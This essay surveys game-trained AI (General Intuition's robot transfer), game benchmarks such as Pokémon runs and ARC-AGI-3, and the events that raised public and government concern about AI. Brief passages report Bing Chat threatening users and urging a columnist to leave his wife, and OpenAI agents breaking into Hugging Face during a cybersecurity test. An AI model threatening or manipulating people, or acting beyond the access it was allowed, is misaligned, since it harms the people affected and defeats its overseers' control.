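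Medal also records what the player did. Packy McCormick, who writes the newsletter Not Boring, and Pim de Witte, General Intuition's chief executive, describe the data in a joint essay (McCormick and De Witte (2026), in *World Models*). Medal's software stores the name of each in-game action, such as "Move Forward", but never the key the player pressed. General Intuition therefore doesn't need an inverse dynamics model, and it doesn't need to read buttons off a picture of a controller as NitroGen's developers did. The names probably also make it easier to combine data from different games, which use different keys for the same action.

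The essay argues that models trained on inferred actions can look good on benchmarks but struggle in unusual cases. For example, a cockpit video may not show a pilot using the rudder while landing. This seems right, but VPT and Dreamer 4's world model both needed only about 100 hours of labelled play, so labels for billions of clips may be less useful than they appear.

Players also choose which moments to upload, and they tend to pick their best performances and narrowest escapes. These clips are useful for teaching a model about rare events. De Witte says Medal receives more simulated accidents in a day than happen across the whole United States (Takahashi, 2026, *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation*). But a short clip of a narrow escape shows little of how the player planned the previous two hours. In the GamesBeat interview *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B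 valuation for AI frontier models*, de Witte dismissed the worry that the clips are mostly victories and said the company has access to many other kinds of data.

### What has to carry over

McCormick and De Witte divide the problem of moving from games to robots into three parts:

- **Controls.** A game controller has a few sticks and buttons. A humanoid robot has somewhere between twenty and sixty joints, and moving a finger also depends on where the arm is.
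- **Sensors.** Some work requires touch or depth sensing, which gameplay clips don't include.
- **Surroundings.** Real places are messier than games, and it is harder to choose the right action in a crowded stadium than on an empty field.

They say nobody understands these three kinds of transfer well or has found scaling laws for them, meaning formulas that predict how much performance will improve with more data. They describe expecting training on a game controller to carry over cleanly to a humanoid hand as "a bet without scaling laws to back it up."

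General Intuition avoids most of the first two problems by choosing machines that a person could steer with a game controller and by relying on cameras. A four-legged robot suits this approach because its built-in software usually moves the legs while an operator sets the speed and direction. Steering one by its front camera is a lot like steering a character in a first-person game.

This choice makes success more likely but less informative about the economy as a whole. The same approach might work for delivery robots, drones and forklifts, but plumbing, nursing and cooking depend on hands. McCormick and De Witte put humanoids later on the company's roadmap.

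### Eight minutes of robot data

According to Silicon Canals, General Intuition trained the model entirely on games and then fine-tuned it on eight minutes of real-world robot data. The robot had only a front camera and operated in an office where people walked through and new objects appeared while it moved. De Witte told GamesBeat that the company had transferred its models to real robots much faster than it expected.

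General Intuition fine-tuned the model on a small amount of robot data and then tested it in a place that may have been new to it. Some coverage has called this result zero-shot, which can't be right about the robot, because the model had trained on data from a robot. It could be right about the surroundings. If the company recorded the eight minutes somewhere else, the office was new to the model, and perhaps the objects were too. This would fit de Witte's later claim, which Takahashi reports, that the company's models can act in environments they have never seen.

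General Intuition does not appear to have published the number of trials, the success rate, a baseline, or exactly what the robot had to do. Any of these could change how to interpret the demonstration. Wandering around an office for a minute without hitting anyone is much easier than finding a particular room. And if the company filmed thirty attempts and released the best one, the robot may usually fail.

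The lack of a baseline is the most serious gap, because eight minutes may be less impressive than it sounds. Generalist AI, a start-up, pretrains its models on physical manipulation instead of games. In its *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, a robot model learned ten simple tasks, such as twisting the lid off a jar, from only five minutes of data per task, and succeeded 83% of the time on average. Standard Intelligence's car also needed little driving data, after pretraining on screen recordings. So a model that needs little robot data has probably had good pretraining, but not necessarily on games.

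For many years, engineers have built robots that can get around an office, using maps, extra sensors and hand-written rules to avoid people and furniture. The demonstration is interesting because of how the robot learned, but there are no published measurements of that.

### Studies with a control

Other robotics researchers do publish such comparisons. The Robot Report gives results for an earlier Generalist model, GEN-1, on tasks such as folding T-shirts and packing phones. Models trained from scratch succeeded 19% of the time on average. Those that started from the company's first model, GEN-0, succeeded 64% of the time, and GEN-1 reached 99%. Without the 19% figure, a reader couldn't tell how much of the 64% came from pretraining.

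At least two studies have made this kind of comparison for games. *D2E* (2025) is the closer of the two to General Intuition's approach, since it pretrained models on recordings of people playing ordinary desktop games. It then trained them on robot tasks and compared them with models without that pretraining. The game-trained models started improving immediately, while the others made little progress at first. This suggests that something learned from games was useful for controlling robots.

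*D2E* used simulated robots for its navigation tests and main manipulation benchmark, though, so it provides little evidence about how robots would handle real cameras and slippery floors. The researchers also concluded that, for manipulation, precise human supervision was more important than the amount and variety of data. If that holds more widely, it makes Medal's recorded actions more valuable, but it also makes it less likely that a few billion more clips will teach a robot to use its hands.

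*From Gameplay to Policy* (2026) tested gameplay pretraining on a real robot. People played a kitchen game with their bare hands, and the researchers used ten hours of this play to train a model of affordances, meaning roughly what a hand can do with each object and where. They then taught a Unitree G1 humanoid with a simple gripper to pick up and place objects, pour, and use tools. When the robot had only a few demonstrations to learn from, the pretraining improved its success rate on all three skills.

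This is better evidence that skill can carry over from play to the physical world, and it involves hands, which General Intuition has put off. But the researchers designed the game to produce robot data, so its data differs greatly from clips of people playing shooting games. The control also lacked both the game data and the affordance model, so some of the improvement may come from giving the robot any information about affordances, whatever its source.

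A third paper, *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining* (2026), addresses the mismatch in controls by adding a stage of training on recorded gameplay to a model built for robots. The model learns to predict keyboard and mouse actions during that stage and then returns to the robot's own controls, so nobody has to match key presses to joint movements. If this works well, the difference between a controller and a humanoid hand may be less of an obstacle than McCormick and De Witte fear.

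### An experiment that would isolate the games

General Intuition could find out how much the games contribute by giving several models the same eight minutes of robot data and changing only what they learned beforehand:

| Training before the robot data | What a comparison with the game-trained model would show |
|---|---|
| None | Whether pretraining on games helps at all |
| The same clips without the actions | Whether the recorded actions help, or only the video |
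| Ordinary video of streets and buildings | Whether games are better than other footage |
| Data from other robots | Whether games can replace robot data |

The first comparison is also the easiest to run, since it only requires training one more model on eight minutes of data. It would be a weak test by itself, because a model with no earlier training starts with no information about doors or people, and almost any pretrained model should beat it. The second and third comparisons come closer to testing General Intuition's claim that models learn something from people's actions in games that they don't learn from ordinary video.

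The company should also repeat the experiment with more robot data. If the game-trained model does as well with eight minutes of robot data as one without game training does with 80, game training has saved 72 minutes of recording, which an engineer could do in a morning. Game training would be much more useful if it still helped when the robot had hundreds of hours of its own data, or if it taught the robot to handle rare accidents that nobody would want to stage.

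It would take a fair number of trials to get a clear answer. Say the game-trained robot really succeeds 80% of the time and the other 60%. With $n$ trials each, the typical chance error in the measured difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.4}{n}},$$

which is 14 percentage points for 20 trials and 6 points for 100. A gap of 20 points could easily be luck in the first case but probably not in the second.

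Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) shows how to run such trials. It compared robot models pretrained on many tasks with models trained on a single task. Testers ran the models in random order without knowing which was which, because a tester who hopes one model will win may unintentionally put the objects in easier places for it. The pretrained models were more successful and learned new tasks from a fraction of the data. Their pretraining data came from robots, but the same testing procedure would work for models pretrained on games.

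The experiment may be easier to interpret if it is run soon. GamesBeat reports that General Intuition has started a platform called Nerve, which pays people to play games and to operate robots remotely. If later models also train on recordings of the robot work, it will be harder to tell what they learned from games.

### What investors' money shows

Investors have been much less cautious than this evidence would suggest. General Intuition announced in June 2026 that it had raised $320 million at a $2.3 billion valuation, though GamesBeat reports that the round closed in January. In September it raised another $220 million at a $6.2 billion valuation, bringing its total to more than $650 million, according to Takahashi. Its valuation therefore almost tripled in about eight months.

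This is some evidence that the method works, because investors risk their own or their clients' money and can ask for results that a company doesn't publish. De Witte attributed the talks about a new round to research progress since January, so the investors in September may well have seen more robot tests than the public has.

But investors can value a company highly without thinking it is likely to succeed. If success would make General Intuition worth $100 billion and failure would make it worthless, a 6.2% chance of success would justify a $6.2 billion valuation (ignoring the years of waiting). On the same assumption, the rise from $2.3 billion would mean that investors' estimate of that chance nearly tripled, from 2.3% to 6.2%, but they would still expect the plan to fail. The September investors also bought only about 3.5% of the company, so the price reflects what a few enthusiasts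 would pay for a small share.

Investors could also make money without any robots. *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company turned down a $500 million offer from OpenAI for the gaming video data. De Witte also wants to sell better computer-controlled opponents to game developers. Selling the data or the opponents could be very profitable without bringing transformative AI any closer.

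Investors are also funding approaches that aren't specific to gameplay. Generalist AI raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation in June (Dotson, 2026, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*). By March, AMI and World Labs, which take other approaches to world models, had each raised more than $1 billion. Investors seem to believe that someone will make general-purpose robots work, and they are funding several incompatible guesses about how. Alexandre LeBrun, AMI's chief executive, predicted that within six months "every company will call itself a World Model to raise funding", which is a reason to give some of this investment less weight.

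Another problem with using investment as an alarm is that the public can hear about it late. The January round stayed out of the news for about five months. McCluskey had suggested in advance that a flood of venture capital could be an alarm, but he thought it was nearly as likely to be a false alarm as a real one.

Customers would provide better evidence than investors, because they pay for what a model can do now. General Intuition has begun working with a few companies in games, simulation and robotics, but *General Intuition Closed a $220 Million Round at a $6.2 Billion Valuation* (2026) describes the company's commercial products as early-stage. MIRA, the world model the company demonstrated in June, covers a single game. A warehouse that tried the company's robots alongside ones trained without games, and then paid to keep the game-trained ones, would come close to running the missing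 experiment.

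## Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3: general models tested on games

General Intuition uses games to train models, while other researchers use them to test models that learned mainly from text, images and code. Success on such a test is better evidence that AI is becoming general than success in a game the model trained on, because the tested model has to rely on abilities it learned elsewhere.

### Games that forecasters named in advance

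In their 2016 survey for AI Impacts, a research group, Katja Grace and colleagues also asked machine learning researchers when AI would have a 50% chance of managing particular tasks, several of which were games:

| Task | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of *Angry Birds* | 2019 | Good human players were still beating the programs in 2019 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
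| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, from video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but didn't learn from video of the screen |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice | 2023 | EfficientZero matched human scores on a typical game in 2021, after two hours of practice |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in 2020 |
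| Play a random new game as well as a novice, after ten minutes | About 2028 | ARC-AGI-3 is probably the closest test |
| Beat the best Go players after no more games than they have played | About 2034 | AlphaGo and its successors needed far more games |

Apart from *Angry Birds*, AI has had the most trouble with the tasks that limit how much it can practice. Agent57 met the harder Atari target about five years early, but it needed nearly 80 billion frames, about 40 years of play.

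The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about when someone will announce the first "weakly general AI". To qualify, a single system has to do well in a Turing test, on Winograd schemas and on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It must also learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play. The game is hard to learn by trial and error because the player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points.

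In 2018, an OpenAI agent sometimes explored all 24 rooms, but only after more than a year's worth of play, and it couldn't do anything else. Language models later became good at the maths and pronoun tests. The question was still open in 2025. By then, laboratories had mostly moved on from Atari and had little reason to build one system that met all four conditions. The delay therefore partly reflected what researchers found interesting, which matters to anyone using the question as an alarm.

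### Pokémon and the software around the model

In February 2025 Anthropic began a live stream of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing *Pokémon Red*, a 1996 game in which the player explores a world, trains creatures and defeats eight gym leaders. An earlier Claude model had failed to leave the house where the game starts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat three gym leaders in Anthropic's tests. But in *Measuring AGI*, Kamradt (2025) recalled that it once got stuck in the same place for three days on the stream. Greg Kamradt is president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the ARC-AGI tests.

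A language model needs supporting software, often called a harness, to play Pokémon. The harness sends the model a picture of the screen, the model replies with a button to press, and the harness presses it. After thousands of turns the conversation becomes too long for the model to read, so the harness has the model summarise what has happened and continue from the summary. If the summary leaves out that a tunnel was a dead end, the model may walk into it again.

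Claude could keep notes in a file and use a tool that walked its character to a chosen spot on the screen. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which finished the almost identical *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, had more help. Its harness read data from the game's memory and drew a text map of everywhere the character had been. Gemini could also call separate copies of itself to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles.

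Gemini's first complete run took about 813 hours, compared with the 25 to 30 a person usually needs. Joel Zhang, the independent developer who ran it, kept improving the harness during the run. A second run, using the same model and a finished harness, took about 406 hours. Someone who saw only the times for the two runs might have thought that Google had released a better model. Zhang warned viewers not to treat the run as a benchmark, because Claude and Gemini had different tools and received different information.

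Step counts have the same problem as hours. The developer of another stream reported that OpenAI's o3 finished *Pokémon Red* in about 18,000 steps and GPT-5 in about 6,500. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-5 was better, since both models used the same developer's software. But one step on that stream could include several button presses, so neither number is comparable to a count of Claude's actions.

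#### Whether slow progress counted against short timelines

Some people took Claude's struggles as evidence that AGI was further off than AI companies suggested. One participant in an online debate about timelines wrote that, after talking to chatbots in 2022, they would have expected AI to solve Pokémon within three years. Models' training data probably included plenty about the game, so their failures suggested that their apparent common sense was partly an illusion.

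Others replied that Claude was doing well for a model nobody had trained to play games, and that laboratories would soon start training for this kind of task. One of them said that if language models still played games other than Pokémon below a child's level at the end of 2025, that would be a significant reason to expect longer timelines. This person excluded Pokémon because developers had already tuned their software for it and a laboratory could train on it.

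Progress since then has been fast. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions in passing that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of the same game. By the end of 2026, AI agents had also killed *Minecraft*'s Ender Dragon and finished *Cyberpunk 2077*. The sceptics were right that the models of early 2025 were bad at long tasks, but this turned out to be weak evidence about how soon they would improve.

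Finishing the game is also weak evidence that AGI is near. Kamradt pointed out that models have a lot of Pokémon in their training data. As with Minecraft recipes, a model can get the location of the next gym from a walkthrough in that data instead of working it out.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The computer scientist François Chollet based the ARC-AGI tests on his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. He considers skill alone a poor measure because developers can increase a system's skill by giving it enough practice or data. Agent57's 40 years of Atari play are an extreme case. Kamradt adds that developers knew the Atari games beforehand and could build their own understanding into their programs, so part of the intelligence came from the developers.

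ARC-AGI-3 therefore consists of games that nobody outside the foundation should have seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, 25 public and 110 private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to work out the rules by trying things and guess what counts as winning.

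The foundation worked to make the games different from one another. One check was whether a single program at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined could solve both games. If so, the games were probably too similar. The foundation also rejected games that random moves could win too easily.

#### How the scoring works

An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes. If people need $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, it scores

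$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap that allows a little extra credit for beating people. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. (In practice, the foundation stops an agent at about five times the human number, to save money.) The square punishes an agent that tries everything until something works.

Later levels are harder and count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5, for a total of 15. Suppose an agent finishes the first three levels with twice as many actions as people and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

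$$\frac{(1+2+3) \times 0.25}{15} = 10\%.$$

The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and set $h$ to roughly the median number of actions among those who completed the level. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level, and for many games six or more did.

The headline comparison at launch was that humans solved 100% of the games and the best AI scored below 1%. The Decoder pointed out that these figures aren't on the same scale. The human figure means that some people finished every game, while the AI figure measures efficiency. A typical person would fail to finish some games and would score well below 100% on the AI scale. The gap in March 2026 was still very large, since the models couldn't finish most levels that ordinary people solved in minutes.

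#### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported no improvement two months after the launch. The foundation called one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model", which roughly means that a model identified what an action did but drew the wrong conclusion about the game. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

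OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives it two scores, because the foundation now tests models in two ways. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. With a "provider adapter", the developer's own system also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets long. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, has the latest scores, from December:

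| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% | |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | |
| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.10% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
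| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. It did this by turning each game into a compact set of logical rules, tracking the pieces in its own shorthand, and planning with both. In the standard set-up, the whole test cost less at the highest reasoning setting ($26,098) than at medium ($48,090), because the model wasted fewer moves.

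The rise took only about two months, but the scoring formula squares efficiency, which makes it look more sudden than it was. If an agent finished every level with the same efficiency, a score of 7.78% would mean an efficiency of 28%, and 62.7% would mean 79%. A nearly threefold improvement in efficiency can therefore appear as an eightfold rise in score, though this is only a rough guide because real agents fail some levels outright.

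#### How much of the score belongs to the software

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% to the supporting software. The Pokémon results have the same problem, but here the foundation ran the model both ways and published both scores, so readers can see the size of the effect.

The headline is overstated. The adapter contains no advice about the games. It lets the model remember its own reasoning, which seems fair, since people do that unaided. Without the adapter, Astra also did about eight times as well as GPT-5.6 Sol.

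Models can score much higher with software written with particular games in mind. In an early test, the foundation gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness that researchers had built after studying three of the public games. The model's score on one variant of another game rose from 0% to 97.1%, but on a second game it stayed at 0%. Zeng and colleagues later reached about 99% on the public games with a more general method, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens in the game and uses it to plan. But the public games are easier than the private ones, and anyone can study them.

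Some of the original difficulty may also have come from reading a grid of coloured cells rather than from learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games as text, keeping the logic as close as possible, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. The same model had scored 0.40% on the private games. The comparison is loose, since some puzzles lost their spatial element and the five originals were among the easier games, but it suggests that reading the grid was a large part of the difficulty. If so, some of the later improvement may be in handling images.

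#### What counting actions leaves out

A model can think for any length of time between moves without losing points. GPT-6 Astra learned each game from very few moves and scored 99.9%, but this cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. People finish most of the games in a few minutes.

The score also doesn't account for what the model learned before the test, which is a serious gap in a measure of learning efficiency. A laboratory could have a model practise on a million invented puzzle games, and a new game would then be much like ones it had already played. Kamradt said he would ideally divide by the energy a system uses and the amount of training data it needed, but AI companies don't publish these figures.

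The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two ARC-AGI tests, perhaps by accident. Those tests are static puzzles in which the player works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, it supplied the grids as numbers without saying which colour each number stood for, but the model's reasoning used the right colours. Keeping a game private prevents a model from memorising the answer, but developers can still train the model on similar games.

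### Comparing them as alarms

Pokémon gets more attention than ARC-AGI-3, which few people outside AI have heard of. Millions of people know the game, and anyone can watch a stream of it. But nobody had set conditions for a Pokémon run in advance, and each new run used different software. Anyone who wanted to dismiss Gemini's success could point to its map, its helpers or the walkthroughs in its training data.

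ARC-AGI-3 was much better prepared because the foundation published its criterion for success before any model came close to meeting it. A system had to match human efficiency on private games it had never seen. In 2025 Kamradt had also said that success on a hundred unseen games would support a claim about AI that nobody could yet make.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. On the same day, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the result was impressive but not proof of AGI, and that he expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". When GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported both the score and users' complaints about the model's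 faults.

These objections are reasonable. Puzzles with a clear win condition are the kind of task current models do best, and the test includes no difficult customers or month-long projects. Kamradt himself said only that if AI can't learn such games as well as people, we don't have AGI. It doesn't follow that we do have it once AI can. People could therefore be reassured when AI failed the test without being committed to alarm if it passed.

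The low scores on ARC-AGI-3 didn't stay reassuring for long either. In May 2026 the best models scored under 1%, no better than at launch, but four months later one of them had reached 99.9%. Kamradt had said in 2025 that he expected the test to last for years.

Each version of ARC-AGI has been beaten faster than the one before. The first came out in 2019 and wasn't beaten until late 2024. The second came out in March 2025, and by July 2026 GPT-5.6 was scoring above 90% on both, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The third was beaten in less than six months. The ability has also spread quickly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent, built on an openly available model, that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition with one graphics card and no internet access.

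The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Replacing a solved test makes sense because the tests are meant to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people. The foundation also argues that the first version was a useful indicator, because progress on it came as reasoning models arrived, and then coding agents that companies would pay for. That seems broadly right, though it means that scores on the test reflected a change that was already under way.

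Replacing each test that AI passes with a harder one is a problem for an alarm, because attention moves to the new test, on which AI scores badly, and people can feel that little has changed. The release of a new version would be a good time to follow Grace's advice, since every model starts with a low score. A government or an AI company could commit to a specific precaution if a model reaches, say, 50% in the standard set-up. ARC-AGI-3's definition of success came with prize money but no such commitment.

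## What has raised public and government concern

Worry about AI has grown a great deal since 2022, and governments have begun to respond, but game results contributed very little to either. Chatbots did the most to spread worry at first. In 2026 the main causes were an attack by AI agents on another company's computers and evidence that AI was speeding up AI research.

### A fire alarm that its author retracted

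In April 2022, two months before OpenAI released VPT, a LessWrong user urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds a lot of work on AI risk, to "pull the fire-alarm". The user estimated a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years.

The reason was a single week of new research, which included PaLM, a large language model from Google, and a robot that used a language model's internal dialogue to work through long sequences of actions. The author thought researchers had shown basically working versions of most of the pieces needed for an agent that could plan in the real world, and that combining them might not take long.

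The post called for mass public advocacy to restrict the use of computing power. It also asked who was supposed to sound the alarm, and suggested Karnofsky. A commenter pointed out that Karnofsky had a conflict of interest because his wife was the president of Anthropic.

Many replies were critical. One person wrote that the post contained no plan, so the movement would use up its credibility and nothing would happen. Another expected a successful alarm to produce hasty, badly designed laws. The author had argued that false alarms weren't a concern, because AI's effects would be obvious within a few years even if disaster hadn't struck. A critic answered that many things affect society without being catastrophic, and that the author hadn't named any event that could prove the prediction wrong.

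In a note added on 10 April, the author called the post "rash and ill-conceived" and apologised to everyone on the site. The author still believed the probability but no longer thought an alarm would lead to a well-coordinated effort. The author also conceded that AI built in this way might not be able to improve itself very quickly.

This partly fits Yudkowsky's account of the smoke-filled room, since someone raised an alarm, saw how others reacted and backed down. But several critics gave good reasons to think that an alarm without a plan would fail, rather than just pretending to be calm, and the author came to agree with them.

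Later commenters were kinder to the post. One said it had been only a little ahead of its time. Another wrote three years afterwards that it had been right, and that people who disagreed with it had lost their bets. That commenter also said ChatGPT came out a month after the retraction, but the gap was almost eight months.

We can't yet tell whether the forecast was right, because its window of three to seven years ends in April 2029, and even then one outcome can't refute a 30% forecast. But one critic strongly disagreed that there was even a 10% chance of AGI within ten years, and that now looks like the worse estimate.

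Language models shortened another commenter's AGI timeline more than the game-playing system AlphaGo did. They said they had once thought AGI was 60 to 90 years away, then 40 to 60 years after AlphaGo, and 15 to 30 after the language model GPT-2. By April 2022, after further results from scaling up models, they gave an 80% chance that it was 2 to 15 years away.

### ChatGPT and Bing Chat

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five months after VPT. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users about two months after its release.

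ChatGPT alarmed people because they could talk to it themselves and knew that everyone else was doing the same. That is much closer to common knowledge than anything VPT produced, although OpenAI had also made VPT freely available to anyone who knew how to run it. People weren't reacting to an ability to carry out long tasks. Researchers often measure that ability by how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* reports that the original ChatGPT model could manage only 36 seconds.

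The Pew Research Center reported in *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) that 37% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, and 38% in December 2022. The share barely changed in the year that included VPT, then rose to 52% by August 2023. Pew didn't ask people why their views had changed, but since concern had barely risen before, ChatGPT and the chatbots that followed it are the most likely explanation.

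Microsoft released the chatbot Bing Chat in February 2023. It threatened some users and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post about the episode, describes a media furore and two sceptics who became more worried, Gary Marcus and Russ Roberts. Roberts, who hosts the podcast EconTalk, seemed "pretty much won over" after an interview about the risk of extinction.

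Marcus still didn't think that language models were really intelligent, but he had become more worried because OpenAI and Microsoft had released their products so quickly and pushed Google into doing the same. No capability milestone would have had this effect on him, and three years later he wasn't persuaded by GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 either. The post acknowledges that two people are too few to generalize from, but Marcus's case shows that people can become more worried about AI without becoming more impressed by it.

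In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open letter called for laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, according to Contrary Research. Because the letter named GPT-4, its signatories were responding to language models. In May, many industry leaders signed a statement on extinction risk from AI, and in November the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

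No laboratory paused, but each statement made the next one easier to sign. This fits Grace's account, in which concern grows gradually, better than the idea of a fire alarm.

### AI that does AI research

By 2026 many specialists were watching how much AI contributed to its own development. If AI helps researchers build better AI, and the better AI then helps them more, progress could become very fast. A measure of AI's contribution is therefore more directly related to transformative AI than any game score.

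In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights each task by how long it would take people. For example, if Claude led one eight-hour task and people led four two-hour tasks, Claude would have led 50% of the work but only one of the five tasks.

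This is a much more demanding standard than writing code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, but people were still deciding what most of that code should do. The 26% figure also depends partly on Claude's ratings of its own work, so a change in how generously Claude rates would look like a change in the work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, instead measures how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. In October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Over the same period, success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

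The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so the rise may be partly due to researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Researchers also complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". In an earlier post from September with the same main title, OpenAI reported that high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote. A laboratory can have agents do half of its medium-sized tasks and still depend on people to choose them.

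Neither figure shows how much faster AI is improving as a result. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, studied this question at Anthropic, which gave it access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate on a benchmark of clearly defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. However, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The study also had no control group, and progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

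Ajeya Cotra, whose 2022 forecast came out just after VPT with no apparent connection to it, has been explicit about what moved her this time. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and much bigger than the July break-in. (She works at METR but did not work on the assessment.)

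She argued that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the pace requires algorithms to supply 1.5 units of progress instead of 0.5, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of the progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

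Better algorithms in turn require both labour, $L$, and computing power for experiments, $C$. If the two are equally important, a simple model of the rate of improvement is

$$\text{rate} \propto \sqrt{L \times C}.$$

With $C$ unchanged, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra put the increase needed at four to nine times. She then raised this to about ten times, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and the model is very simple, so the agreement between ten and twelve is only weak support for either figure.

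Others were less surprised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same for months and that people should have believed them. He made only minor changes to his own expectations. So even people who follow AI closely disagreed about whether the document was a major warning or contained little new.

### What caused the political response in 2026

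In July 2026 OpenAI agents that were taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a warning shot, unlike any of the game results, and a series of responses followed. It is tempting to treat them all as its effects, but the people responsible gave different reasons:

| Response | Date in 2026 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | Summer | The break-in |
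| Employees of AI companies sign "Pacing the Frontier" | 28 July | Automated AI research |
| Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slowdown | September | Both |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | The break-in |

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 signatories on the day it came out, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The letter doesn't mention the break-in at OpenAI, although the caption in ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) correctly places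 it after that incident, which could make it look like a response.

The signatories did not give the break-in as their reason for signing, though it may have persuaded some of them and may have brought the letter more attention than it would have had a month earlier.

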